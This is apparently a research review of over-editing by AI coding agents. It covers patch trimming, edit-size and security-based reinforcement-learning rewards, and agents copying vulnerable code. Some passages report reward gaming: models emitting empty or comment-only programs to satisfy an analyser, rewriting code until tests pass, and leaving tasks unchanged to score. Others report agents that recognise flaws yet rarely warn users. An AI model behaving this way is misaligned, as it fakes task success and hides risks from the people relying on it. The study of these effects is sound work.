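Asking for small patches worked well on single functions. The evidence from repositories is less encouraging, but also less direct. Luo and colleagues examined 28 systems. Those with prompts that explicitly asked for minimal changes wrote patches 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% larger for those without the instruction. Luo and colleagues conclude that such prompts barely help. But the systems also differed in their models, tools and methods, and nobody ran the same system with and without the instruction. Some teams may have added the instruction because their system wrote large patches. Zhu and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their result is much better evidence about prompts, though for much easier tasks.

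Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished patches from four systems and asked it to make them more concise. The patches shrank, in one case from 691% larger than the developers' to 42% larger, but each system lost between 29 and 44 of the tasks it had solved. The model evidently cut code that the fixes depended on.

Goel and colleagues tested two ways to trim patches. In the self-audit, a model saw its own patch, or one by a closely related model, and had to justify each part or drop it. Pruning reverts a block whenever both the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass without it. Neither method used the new tests that determine whether the task is solved. They judged the results by the stricter check, under which a block counts as needed if it matches the developer's behavior.

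| Method | Patches | Unneeded blocks removed (recall) | Removed blocks that were unneeded (precision) | Patches still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning | 2,495 | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Only what both would remove | 2,344 | 27.1% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Pruning finds nearly twice as much of the surplus, but more than half of the code it removes should have stayed. The 89.1% figure also makes pruning look safer than it is, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had a single code block, which the method never removes, so pruning could not have broken them. All the failures must come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

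The self-audit distinguished better between wanted and unwanted code. Among blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, models dropped 40.5% of those that added behavior the developer hadn't wanted, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's version. They dropped 2.6% of the blocks that were needed to pass the tests. Models can apparently tell, to some extent, whether untested code serves the task.

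In the invoice service, that distinction separates the ownership check from the debug route. If the ownership check were a separate block, say in a shared file of permission rules, pruning would delete it along with the debug route, since no test covers either. A model that had to justify each block could argue that the task implies the ownership check, but would struggle to justify the debug route. Nobody has measured how often models judge security checks correctly in such an audit.

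TRIM did less damage. On SWE-bench Verified, where it relied on tests that the agent had written or run, 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests after trimming. But TRIM left 237 of those 327 unchanged, so the 3 failures are out of the 93 patches it altered. In the patches that still passed, it removed 20.0% of the changed lines in existing files. Counting new files raises the figure to 63.5%, mostly because of scratch scripts and build and configuration files. In 18 cases, the trimmed patch was the same as the developer's.

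For the kernel fixes, TRIM's only test was a script that had crashed the system before the fix. TRIM could remove any edit as long as the crash didn't come back. As a further check, a language model compared the patches with the developers' versions. The share of patches that stopped the crash and that the model judged equivalent changed by at most about one percentage point after trimming. That is reassuring about the fixes as a whole, but fewer than a quarter of the original patches met this standard. A crash script also can't show whether TRIM removed a check that guarded against some other attack. CHISEL failed in this way when it deleted old security fixes that no test covered.

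Mathai and colleagues also had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, trim the patches with access to the tests. It removed between 2.1% and 13.4% of the changed lines, depending on the agent and on what it was allowed to see. Between 3.8% and 44.9% of its results were unusable, for example because the bug came back or the patch got longer.

Luo and colleagues got better results by training a 27-billion-parameter model to shorten patches, using pairs of long and short patches for the same problem. The model cut the four systems' average patch from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger, while the number of tasks each system solved changed by between −4 and +24 out of 500. These are net changes. On SWE-agent's patches, the shortened versions fixed 43 tasks that had failed before and broke 19 that had worked.

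### Does the surplus widen the attack surface?

None of these studies counted entry points, channels or stored data. Mathai and colleagues say that smaller security fixes reduce unnecessary attack surface, but they measured the fixes in lines. The surplus's effect on the attack surface must therefore be inferred, and it depends on the type of surplus.

Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified are tests and documentation, which usually add nothing an attacker can reach. An extra check inside an existing function doesn't add an entry point either, and it may make the function safer. Renaming variables and reorganizing calculations doesn't change the program's entry or exit points, but it makes a patch harder to review, so a reviewer could miss a mistake.

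Some of the backup resources and reporting features in Zhu and colleagues' categories probably read or write files, which would create entry or exit points under Manadhata and Wing's definition. But backup resources appeared in just 3.2% of the high-excess repairs, or about 17 of 530, and some of those only added hard-coded data.

The 1,586 unrequested changes in behavior that Goel and colleagues found are harder to classify. A function that silently ignores an error may process input that it used to refuse. That could matter a great deal to an attacker, but it wouldn't change the number of entry points. Measuring the attack surface before and after reverting each block would show how many of these changes affect it.

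Security scans give a rough idea of how often agents add risks that weren't part of the task. In SecureVibeBench, Chen and colleagues ran the static analyser Semgrep on the agents' C and C++ code. In 4.9% of all attempts, the code worked and avoided the known vulnerability, but Semgrep reported a risk that was absent before the change. The figure was 2.6% for risks that were absent from the developer's version of the same change, so developers had also introduced roughly half of the reported risks.

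Even the 2.6% figure overestimates the real danger. Chen and colleagues checked 120 of the flagged programs by hand and judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions, and 49.6% false alarms. Most of the reports concerned memory errors rather than new ways into the program, though one of the five most common types was sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. The scanner also can't distinguish surplus code from code that is part of a legitimate solution, so these percentages don't measure how often over-editing creates a risk.

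Surplus code has clearly widened the attack surface in some cases. For example, Claude Fable 5's upload service included an interactive debugger that no customer needed. Such cases don't show how often this happens, because researchers report them when they find them and nobody has searched a representative set of patches for them.

Mistakes in unneeded code are more likely to go unnoticed. When Goel and colleagues planted bugs in the agents' patches, the benchmark's tests caught 83.4% of those in needed code and 31.2% of those in unneeded code. The agents' own tests also caught 31.2% of the bugs in unneeded code.

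## Can agents be trained to make smaller edits without solving fewer tasks?

For bugs inside a single function, reinforcement learning with a penalty on edit size has made small models' repairs much smaller while keeping the share of tasks they solve on the first attempt about the same. There is less evidence for tasks that need more than a local fix, and none of the training studies checked whether the smaller edits were more secure.

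### A reward for small repairs

Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing by planting bugs in correct functions, and they used the same method to make training data. They planted one to ten small bugs in each correct program and kept the programs that then failed their tests. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 of these programs.

Their reward for a repair is:

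r = 0.1 − e, if the repair passes the tests

r = −0.2, if it fails them or isn't valid code

Here e is the excess edit distance. Suppose a damaged function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one of them.

| Repair | Tests | Excess edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 1 token | Pass | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Replaces 21 tokens | Pass | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Replaces 31 tokens | Pass | 0.30 | −0.20 |
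| Replaces 41 tokens | Pass | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Any size | Fail | n/a | −0.20 |

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than one that doesn't work. This standard is harsh, since GPT-5.5's average successful repair has an excess of 0.299 on the high reasoning setting and would score about the same as a failure.

Training then compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of its group. The actual groups had 16 attempts, but the calculation is the same for a group of four. If the group contains the repairs that replace 1, 21 and 41 tokens and one failed attempt, the mean reward is −0.125. Relative to that mean, the four attempts score +0.225, +0.025, −0.175 and −0.075, so training discourages the 41-token repair more than twice as strongly as the failed attempt.

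When Zhu and colleagues rewarded edit size alone, the model repaired 77.5% of the test programs, compared with 73.5% when they rewarded correctness alone. They attribute this largely to how they built the data, in which correct solutions need few edits. The same reward would fail on a task such as the invoice download, where an empty patch scores best on edit size.

### Reinforcement learning against the alternatives

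Zhu and colleagues also tried three kinds of training that take less compute. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the known minimal repairs. In a variant of this, the model makes eight attempts at each program and learns from the three smallest that pass. In preference training, the model learns to favor its smallest passing attempt over its largest.

They tested each version on 400 programs with the kinds of bug used in training, and on another 400 programs with 20 other kinds of bug, such as `any` in place of `all` or `break` in place of `continue`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general test of programming ability on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

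| Training | Task success, familiar bugs | Task success, unseen bugs | Excess edit distance, unseen bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the known repairs mostly taught the model to undo particular kinds of bug. On unseen bugs, more than half of its repairs failed. Its excess there was slightly negative, but that figure makes the model look better than it was because it covers only successful repairs. The model's general programming score also fell by nearly half.

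Preference training and reinforcement learning differed by only about two repairs per 400 programs with unseen bugs, but reinforcement learning led to little more than half as much excess editing. It was also the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score.

The table has no row for the untrained model's repairs, so we can't tell from it whether training lowered task success. A rerun with exactly one bug per program includes that baseline. Reinforcement learning raised task success from 74.5% to 75.3%, or about three more programs in 400, and cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024. Preference training cut the excess further, to 0.013, but task success fell to 64.0%, so its good results in the main comparison evidently depended on the setup.

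The model doesn't seem to need new skills to make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. When that set was large enough, the excess was 0.051, almost the same as after training the whole model, and task success was 79.7%. They conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference, which fits their earlier finding that asking models to keep the original code was enough to shrink their repairs.

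The preference carried over to real bugs in another language. The team used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, and kept only those confined to a single method.

| Model | Bugs fixed, before | Bugs fixed, after | Tokens changed, before | Tokens changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.4% | 7.0% | 51.9 | 35.3 |
| 14 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.5% | 40.3 | 34.5 |

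Edits shrank by about a third for the smaller model and a seventh for the larger one. Task success barely changed, but it was so low to begin with that this is weak evidence that agents able to fix most such bugs would keep their success rate.

### Adding complexity to the reward backfired

Zhu and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on cognitive complexity to the penalty on edit size. The last column of this table is the average complexity that successful repairs added beyond the minimal repair.

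| What the reward counts | Task success | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The reward that included complexity produced the most complex repairs. Added complexity was 0.769, compared with 0.185 for the standard reward, and was even higher than when the reward ignored both size and complexity. Excess edit distance also tripled.

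Zhu and colleagues suspect that the metric is too coarse for small repairs. Cognitive complexity moves in whole points, so two repairs of different sizes can get the same score, while one extra condition causes a sudden jump. That could make the signal useless, but it doesn't really explain why complexity ended up higher than with no penalty. This is one experiment with one small model, and a different weighting might have worked better, but it directly tests putting a complexity metric into a coding reward. Penalizing edit size led to much lower complexity as a side effect.

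### Correctness-only training can make edits grow

Rewarding agents only for passing tests may make over-editing worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. At first, the reward depended only on correctness. As training went on, the models repaired more programs, but their edit cost (the number of lines changed divided by the number of lines in the buggy program) rose past 0.6.

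Rewriting probably became more common because attempts that included it passed more often. Ke and colleagues think the models learned to make large changes until they found a correct program, without working out where the bug was.

Their alternative adds a penalty on edit size, with two safeguards. The penalty applies only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the group is correct:

R = 1 − T · β · σ(z), if the repair is correct

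R = 0, if it isn't

T is 1 when the share of correct attempts in the group reaches a threshold α, and 0 otherwise. z is the number of standard deviations by which a repair's edit cost exceeds the average for the group's correct repairs. σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1, so the penalty cannot exceed β. The best setting found for the 7-billion-parameter model in Python was α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. Each group had eight attempts, so the penalty applied only when at least seven were correct.

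A correct repair always earns more than 0.95 at that setting, so it can't score below a failure, which can happen under Zhu and colleagues' reward. The formula also doesn't use the minimal repair, so a training team could apply it to ordinary tasks.

A maximum penalty of 0.05 sounds trivial, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose the buggy program has 20 lines, and each correct repair changes either one line or nine. The formulas give these advantages:

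| Group | β | One-line repair | Nine-line repair | Failed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short, four long | 0.05 | +0.94 | −0.94 | n/a |
| Four short, four long | 0.25 | +0.94 | −0.94 | n/a |
| Four short, three long, one failed | 0.05 | +0.38 | +0.32 | −2.47 |
| Four short, three long, one failed | 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.15 | −2.44 |

When all eight attempts are correct, β cancels out, so training strongly favors short repairs whatever β's value. If one attempt fails, training mainly discourages failure, and a small β creates little preference for short repairs over long ones. The model therefore learns to make correct repairs first, and shorter ones once it can solve a problem fairly reliably.

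### What happened to task success

Ke and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python and 11,000 Verilog programs, which the models themselves had broken. The Python test had 164 programs with bugs that people had introduced, and the Verilog test had 352. The last column gives the share of single attempts that were correct and changed no more lines than the reference fix.

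| Model and language | Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | Correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | None | 53.8% | 86.5% | 33.7% |
| | Correctness only | 80.5% | 88.4% | 34.3% |
| | With edit penalty | 79.1% | 81.1% | 68.0% |
| 7B, Python | None | 86.3% | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| | Correctness only | 89.8% | 91.9% | 47.4% |
| | With edit penalty | 91.2% | 93.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, Verilog | None | 45.9% | 63.6% | 34.1% |
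| | Correctness only | 47.9% | 65.4% | 18.6% |
| | With edit penalty | 52.6% | 69.9% | 37.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | None | 57.4% | 72.7% | 36.7% |
| | Correctness only | 68.4% | 72.9% | 8.5% |
| | With edit penalty | 68.7% | 72.8% | 68.1% |

The edit penalty lowered the 3B model's first-attempt success rate in Python by 1.5 points and did not reduce first-attempt success in the other three cases. For the 7B model in Verilog, about one in eight successful attempts was as small as the reference fix after correctness-only training, compared with nearly all after training with the penalty.

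The loss shows up in pass@10 for the 3B model in Python, which was 88.43% with the correctness-only reward and 81.09% with the penalty, a difference of about 12 of the 164 programs. With the penalty, the model solved hardly more programs in ten attempts than in one. Before training, it had solved 53.8% in one attempt and 86.5% in ten, so with ten attempts the untrained model beat the trained one. The most likely explanation is that the trained model's attempts had become nearly identical, which would make sense if training keeps pushing it toward the shortest repair it can already produce. The other three cases show no such loss relative to correctness-only training, so the problem may mainly affect weaker models. But a team that runs an agent several times and keeps the best patch should check pass@k as well as pass@1.

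Heavier penalties did cost success. Ke and colleagues varied the threshold and the penalty for the 7B model in Python:

| Threshold α | Penalty β | pass@1 | pass@5 | Correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always on) | 0.05 | 90.7% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 85.1% | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 92.9% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 91.2% | 77.9% |
| 1.1 (never on) | n/a | 89.8% | 91.7% | 47.4% |

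Raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 at the same threshold lowered pass@1 by 2.4 points. It also didn't lead to smaller edits, since fewer repairs were both correct and minimal. The run with a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.20 did worst. In that run, five attempts solved almost nothing that one attempt didn't, which is another sign that the attempts were similar.

The table only weakly supports Ke and colleagues' claim that a low threshold makes the model neglect correctness. With β at 0.05, removing the threshold lowered the score by less than half a point, and the run with a threshold of 0.5 also used a different β. The size of the penalty seems to matter more. They also found that the best settings depend on how hard the dataset is, so a threshold of 0.8 and a β of 0.05 may not suit a new kind of task.

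### Edits without a known small fix

Both teams trained on programs that were correct except for a planted bug. New features and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) can need large edits, and these results don't show how an edit penalty would affect such work.

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, got a step closer with changes from real Rust projects. They split each developer's change into separate functions, had language models write their own versions of the original functions, and asked an editing model to apply the developer's change to those. They then trained Olmo3 7B, the heaviest over-editor of the five models they tested, on 355 such tasks. Their reward multiplies two scores:

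reward = 1 / (1 + 0.33 · D_model / D_developer) × (0.2 · build + 0.4 · old tests + 0.4 · new tests)

D is the number of characters changed plus one, multiplied by the number of lines changed plus one. The developer's own edit is used to estimate the size of the task. "Build" is 1 if the code compiles. The other two terms are the shares of tests passed, one for old tests, which passed before the edit, and one for new tests, which didn't.

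A fully correct edit the same size as the developer's gets a reward of 0.75. If the model returns the function unchanged, and it still compiles and passes the old tests, the size score is almost 1 and the test score is 0.6, which gives a reward of about 0.60. A correct edit with 50% more characters and 40% more lines than the developer's gets about 0.59. A model that writes somewhat long code therefore gets a higher reward for leaving such a function unchanged than for solving the task.

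Most unchanged functions didn't compile once the rest of the developer's change was in place, so leaving a function unchanged usually earned no reward. But editing didn't earn the untrained model much reward either, because its edits passed all the tests in only 12% to 24% of cases, depending on which model had written the original function. After training, 19.94% of the model's answers changed nothing. Zhong and colleagues describe this as the model becoming more conservative when it doesn't know how to complete a request.

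Even so, the trained model solved more tasks on code from four of the five source models. On code from Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of tasks solved rose from 12.4% to 20.9%. It fell only on the model's own code, from 24.1% to 20.3%, or three tasks out of 79. Some of the gain came from the trained model staying within the request. In one task, the untrained model invented a new type with invalid syntax, and the code didn't compile. The trained model added only the case the task required.

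Average edit size fell by roughly half overall after training, but by less on tasks the model solved both before and after. For functions written by Qwen3.5, the average edit shrank from 413 characters to 233 across all tasks, and from 93 to 74 on tasks solved both times. For functions written by Olmo3.1 32B, the average on tasks solved both times stayed about the same. Much of the overall reduction therefore came from tasks the model got wrong at least once, including those where the trained model made no edits.

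The trained model also skipped changes that a task required. It had particular trouble with renaming, which requires the same small change in several places. One task required replacing the type `LexError` with `Reject`. The untrained model did this, but the trained model kept the old return type.

There is even less evidence for whole repositories. In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a capped penalty on large edits in the scores used to train their reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning. Task success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17.8% to 40.7% over the whole training process, so a size penalty can be part of a successful approach to repository work. But Li and colleagues didn't test the approach without the penalty or report patch sizes, so the penalty may have helped, hurt or done nothing. Their reward model also takes only the patch as input, not the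 bug report. It can learn that long patches tend to score badly, but not which tasks need them.

### Are smaller edits safer?

None of these studies counted vulnerabilities, so the evidence that smaller edits are safer is indirect. The best of it comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs without seeing which model had written them. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they picked the one with the lower excess edit distance 94.8% of the time. Added cognitive complexity matched their judgment in only 72.7% of cases. A reviewer with less to read may catch more mistakes, but the experiment didn't test that.

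Smaller edits can also preserve behavior that a rewrite would break. Ke and colleagues describe a function that should round halves away from zero but rounds them toward it. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the function and got negative halves wrong, turning −14.5 into −14. The model trained with the edit penalty fixed the bug by changing two lines. If the code at risk had been a permission check, the smaller edit would have preserved it too.

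However, an edit penalty also discourages adding checks that the code lacks. The trouble with renaming could also affect security fixes that require the same small change in several places. If three routes lack an ownership check and the tests cover only one of them, a model that has learned to skip repeated small changes may fix that one and leave the other two open.

A deeper problem is that Zhu and colleagues and Ke and colleagues both created their training data by planting bugs in correct programs, so the code around each bug was always right and preserving it was always the correct choice. Real repositories contain vulnerable code, and agents already tend to copy it.

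*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* measured that habit. In its main test on real C and C++ projects, the researchers removed code where a memory vulnerability had once occurred and asked an agent to write the missing part. They ran each of 20 tasks in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure. An answer counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the vulnerability didn't crash it.

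All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% secure to 42%. Instructions changed the size of the gap:

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to copy bugs, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

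The effect was smaller when agents built new web services next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighboring services, insecure neighbors lowered the share of correct and secure services by 3.4 points on average, while secure neighbors raised it by 4.4 points. Compared with telling agents to follow the existing style, warning them about existing bugs reduced both the harm from bad examples and the benefit of good ones. The warned agents seemed to rely less on all existing code, without getting better at telling which parts to copy.

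Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When three of the agents were asked to review the vulnerable code they had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written it that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. They rarely volunteered a warning. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which did so most often, mentioned the possible flaw in only 11.8% of its final messages.

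Nobody has tested whether rewarding preservation makes this worse, and it wouldn't necessarily do so. The edit-size rewards are based on comparing a repair with the code it replaces. They give no credit for resembling code elsewhere in the project, and in the C and C++ tasks the agents were writing new code. A model could learn to leave working lines alone without becoming more inclined to copy neighboring code.

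There are still two reasons to expect some harm. First, a model trained to preserve code may learn more broadly that existing code is right and should be imitated. The instruction to follow the project's style encouraged roughly that attitude, and it widened the gap for all five agents. The second reason doesn't depend on how training generalizes. When no test covers a bounds check, a size penalty gives an agent a higher reward for copying code without the check than for adding it, even if the agent could recognize the flaw when asked.

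In a well-secured project, the same tendency would help because the agent would preserve and copy secure patterns. Training on edit size could therefore make agents safer in some repositories and more dangerous in others, and an average over many projects might hide both effects. Running the 20 paired tasks on a model before and after this training would show whether the gap widens.

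## Have security checks worked as rewards?

Several teams have rewarded models for writing code in which a checker finds no vulnerabilities. This is the closest tested alternative to rewarding a smaller attack surface. The models learned to write code with fewer of the faults the checker looks for. It is less clear how much safer the code became, partly because some teams used the same checker for the reward and the final score.

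### Adding a security score to the tests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, present REAL, which scores each program with unit tests and with a static analyser that the team built. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

reward = α · (1 if the analyser finds nothing, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (share of tests passed)

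A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead. With equal weights, a clean program that passes every test earns 1.0. A vulnerable program that passes every test earns 0.5, and so does a clean program that fails every test.

The analyser looks for paths by which a user's input reaches a sensitive operation without first being made safe. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and the program runs it. A program is open to this attack if it pastes the form's contents into the text of its query instead of passing them to the database separately, as parameters. Yao and colleagues designed the analyser to miss as few faults as possible, even if that meant more false alarms.

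*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses a similar sum, weighting function at 0.6 and security at 0.4. The security score comes from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. For the function score, a program that passes no tests can still get 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error or 0.6 for printing something, and the rest depends on passing tests.

PurpCode (Liu, Diwan et al., 2025) first teaches a model explicit rules for secure code, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards that cover both safety and usefulness. SRCode (2026) rewards individual tokens. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, explains the problem this addresses: secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few tokens. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the ownership check takes up 15 of the 200 tokens in patch A, training reinforces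 the other 185 just as strongly, whereas a reward for individual tokens can concentrate on the check.

### What each half of REAL's reward did alone

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on three sets of short programming tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks and covers 17 types of security fault. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all involving database queries. APPS+ has 2,038 training tasks and 519 test tasks. On APPS+, the type checker MyPy replaces the security analyser, so the results concern maintainability.

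The team also trained each model with only one half of the reward. Each cell below gives three percentages of the test tasks: those where the program passed the tests, those where the analyser found nothing, and those where both were true.

| Tasks and model size | Untrained | Tests only | Analyser only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | 12.8 / 36.0 / 3.7 | 73.2 / 14.0 / 8.5 | 7.3 / 92.7 / 7.3 | 58.5 / 79.9 / 39.6 |
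| SecCodePLT+, 3B | 28.0 / 33.5 / 11.0 | 76.8 / 28.0 / 20.7 | 15.9 / 90.2 / 12.2 | 73.8 / 84.8 / 60.4 |
| SecCodePLT+, 7B | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 |
| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41.2 / 54.1 / 20.0 | 77.6 / 4.7 / 2.4 | 35.3 / 100 / 35.3 | 76.5 / 89.4 / 69.4 |
| SafeSQL, 3B | 60.0 / 45.9 / 27.1 | 85.9 / 8.2 / 5.9 | 55.3 / 100 / 55.3 | 84.7 / 100 / 84.7 |
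| SafeSQL, 7B | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 |
| APPS+, 0.5B | 19.7 / 21.8 / 5.0 | 25.0 / 17.3 / 7.5 | 4.4 / 99.8 / 4.4 | 30.6 / 95.6 / 29.1 |
| APPS+, 3B | 49.9 / 14.1 / 9.8 | 56.1 / 14.6 / 11.4 | 46.6 / 93.8 / 44.3 | 55.5 / 92.7 / 52.4 |
| APPS+, 7B | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 | 66.7 / 92.3 / 62.0 |

In early experiments on a different dataset, a model rewarded only for clean code learned to write empty programs or only comments, which score perfectly because they contain no faults. The closest result in the table is the smallest model's on APPS+, where almost all of its programs satisfied the type checker but the share that worked fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The larger models fared better. With the analyser alone, the 7B model's task success barely changed on SafeSQL and rose slightly on SecCodePLT+. An analyser-only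 reward therefore doesn't always lead to empty code, but it does nothing to discourage it.

More surprisingly, training on tests alone reduced the number of SafeSQL tasks for which the 7B model wrote clean code from 75 of 85 to 5. Pasting input into the query may have been the easiest way to pass the tests. The analyser raises some false alarms, but those seem unlikely to explain so large a drop. On SecCodePLT+ the drop was much smaller, from 39.0% to 34.8%. Tests-only training can therefore make a model's code less secure than it was before training, which is a strong argument for including some security penalty in the reward.

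Compared with tests-only training, the combined reward reduced task success only slightly in the larger models. The 7B model completed four fewer of the 164 tasks on SecCodePLT+, one fewer of the 85 on SafeSQL and no fewer on APPS+. The 0.5B model's task success on SecCodePLT+ was much lower, at 58.5% compared with 73.2%.

Supervised training on secure solutions sometimes outperformed REAL. On SecCodePLT+, it gave the 7B model a higher task success rate, 86.6%, but only 46.3% of that model's programs were both working and clean, compared with 61.6% for REAL. For the 0.5B model, supervised training also scored higher on the combined measure, 45.7% to 39.6%.

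The main weakness of these results is that the same analyser gave the reward and decided which programs counted as clean. When Yao and colleagues replaced it in the reward with security unit tests, the 7B model wrote working, clean code for 31.7% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, about half of REAL's share. That comparison favors REAL, because its own analyser judged which code was clean. But task success, which is measured without the analyser, was lower with the security tests, at 63.4% against 75.6%, so the analyser may also have been a better training signal.

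### Clean code that doesn't work

SecureCodeRL shows that a clean scan can mean little. Sijwali and Saha trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on programming-contest problems and tested four versions on 20 problems each.

| Version | Valid Python | Passed at least one test | Clean under Bandit | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 45% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, simple | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
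| Reinforcement learning, fresh start | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, continued | 60% | 5% | 100% | 0.41 |

The 5% is one program that passed at least one test. Bandit found no problems in any program, so the security score was the same for all four versions and accounts for 0.40 of each mean reward. A team that looked only at the Bandit results would conclude that all four versions write perfectly secure code.

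Contest problems also give a model few opportunities to write a vulnerability, since most programs only read some numbers and print others. Bandit can find little in code that isn't valid Python, because it has to parse a program to check it. Sijwali and Saha's earlier comparison of three larger models is consistent with this. StarCoder2-7B had the highest share of clean programs (99.7%) and solved the fewest problems (1.3%), while DeepSeek-6.7B had the lowest share (96.3%) and solved the most (14.3%).

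They describe the study as a pilot and don't claim that the security score improved anything. The study is still a useful warning about any penalty that falls to zero when the program does nothing, such as a count of entry points.

### Are static analysers good enough?

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, make three objections to using static analysers as rewards:

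1. Each analyser supports a fixed set of fault types and languages, so it misses everything else.
2. Thorough analysers such as CodeQL are slow, and training needs thousands of verdicts at every step.
3. Many analysers need code that compiles, but training tasks often ask for a single function.

REAL's results partly support the first objection. Yao and colleagues also found CodeQL ineffective on their tasks, so they wrote their own analyser. It gave a useful reward for 18 types of fault, but the test tasks contain the same types as the training tasks, so the results don't show whether the models learned to avoid any others. The error rates Kadam collected from other studies are also discouraging. CodeQL found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. On the same generated code, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of the programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%.

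The second objection didn't stop REAL, because its analyser only had to handle short programs. The reference solutions average 128 tokens on SecCodePLT+ and 203 on SafeSQL. The objection matters more for a coding agent, because an analyser may have to trace data through a whole repository after every attempt.

The third hardly applies to REAL, whose programs are in Python and have to run for the unit tests anyway. It is also weak for coding agents, because their training tasks already come with a repository that builds and runs.

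### Training a model to judge vulnerabilities

SecCoderX, a method by Wu, Du and colleagues, replaces the analyser with a trained judge. To build the judge, they trained Qwen3-8B on code that people had labeled as vulnerable or safe. The model first learned from explanations that GPT-4.1 had written for some of these examples, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct verdict.

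They also used the vulnerable code to create training tasks. For each piece, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested software projects where it might appear, then wrote a programming task likely to lead a model to produce the same fault. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of fault in five languages. Each task is labelled with its fault type so the judge can check for that fault.

The judge is unreliable. Across four test sets, it averaged 59.4% precision, 81.2% recall and an F1 score of 67.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3%. If half of the code in those sets is vulnerable, as is common when researchers pair each flaw with its fix, flagging everything would give an F1 score of 66.7%. In that case, the judge also flagged more than half of the safe code.

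The reward for a program combines four scores:

reward = format + security + length + security · length · (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the model presents its code correctly. The security score is 2 if the judge finds no fault and 0 otherwise. The other two scores compare the program with the one the untrained model wrote for the same task. The length score is 1 if the new program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the structures of the two programs match. The reward includes no tests because writing them for so many tasks would cost too much.

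| Program | Judge's verdict | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | Safe | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Same length | Vulnerable | any | 2.0 |
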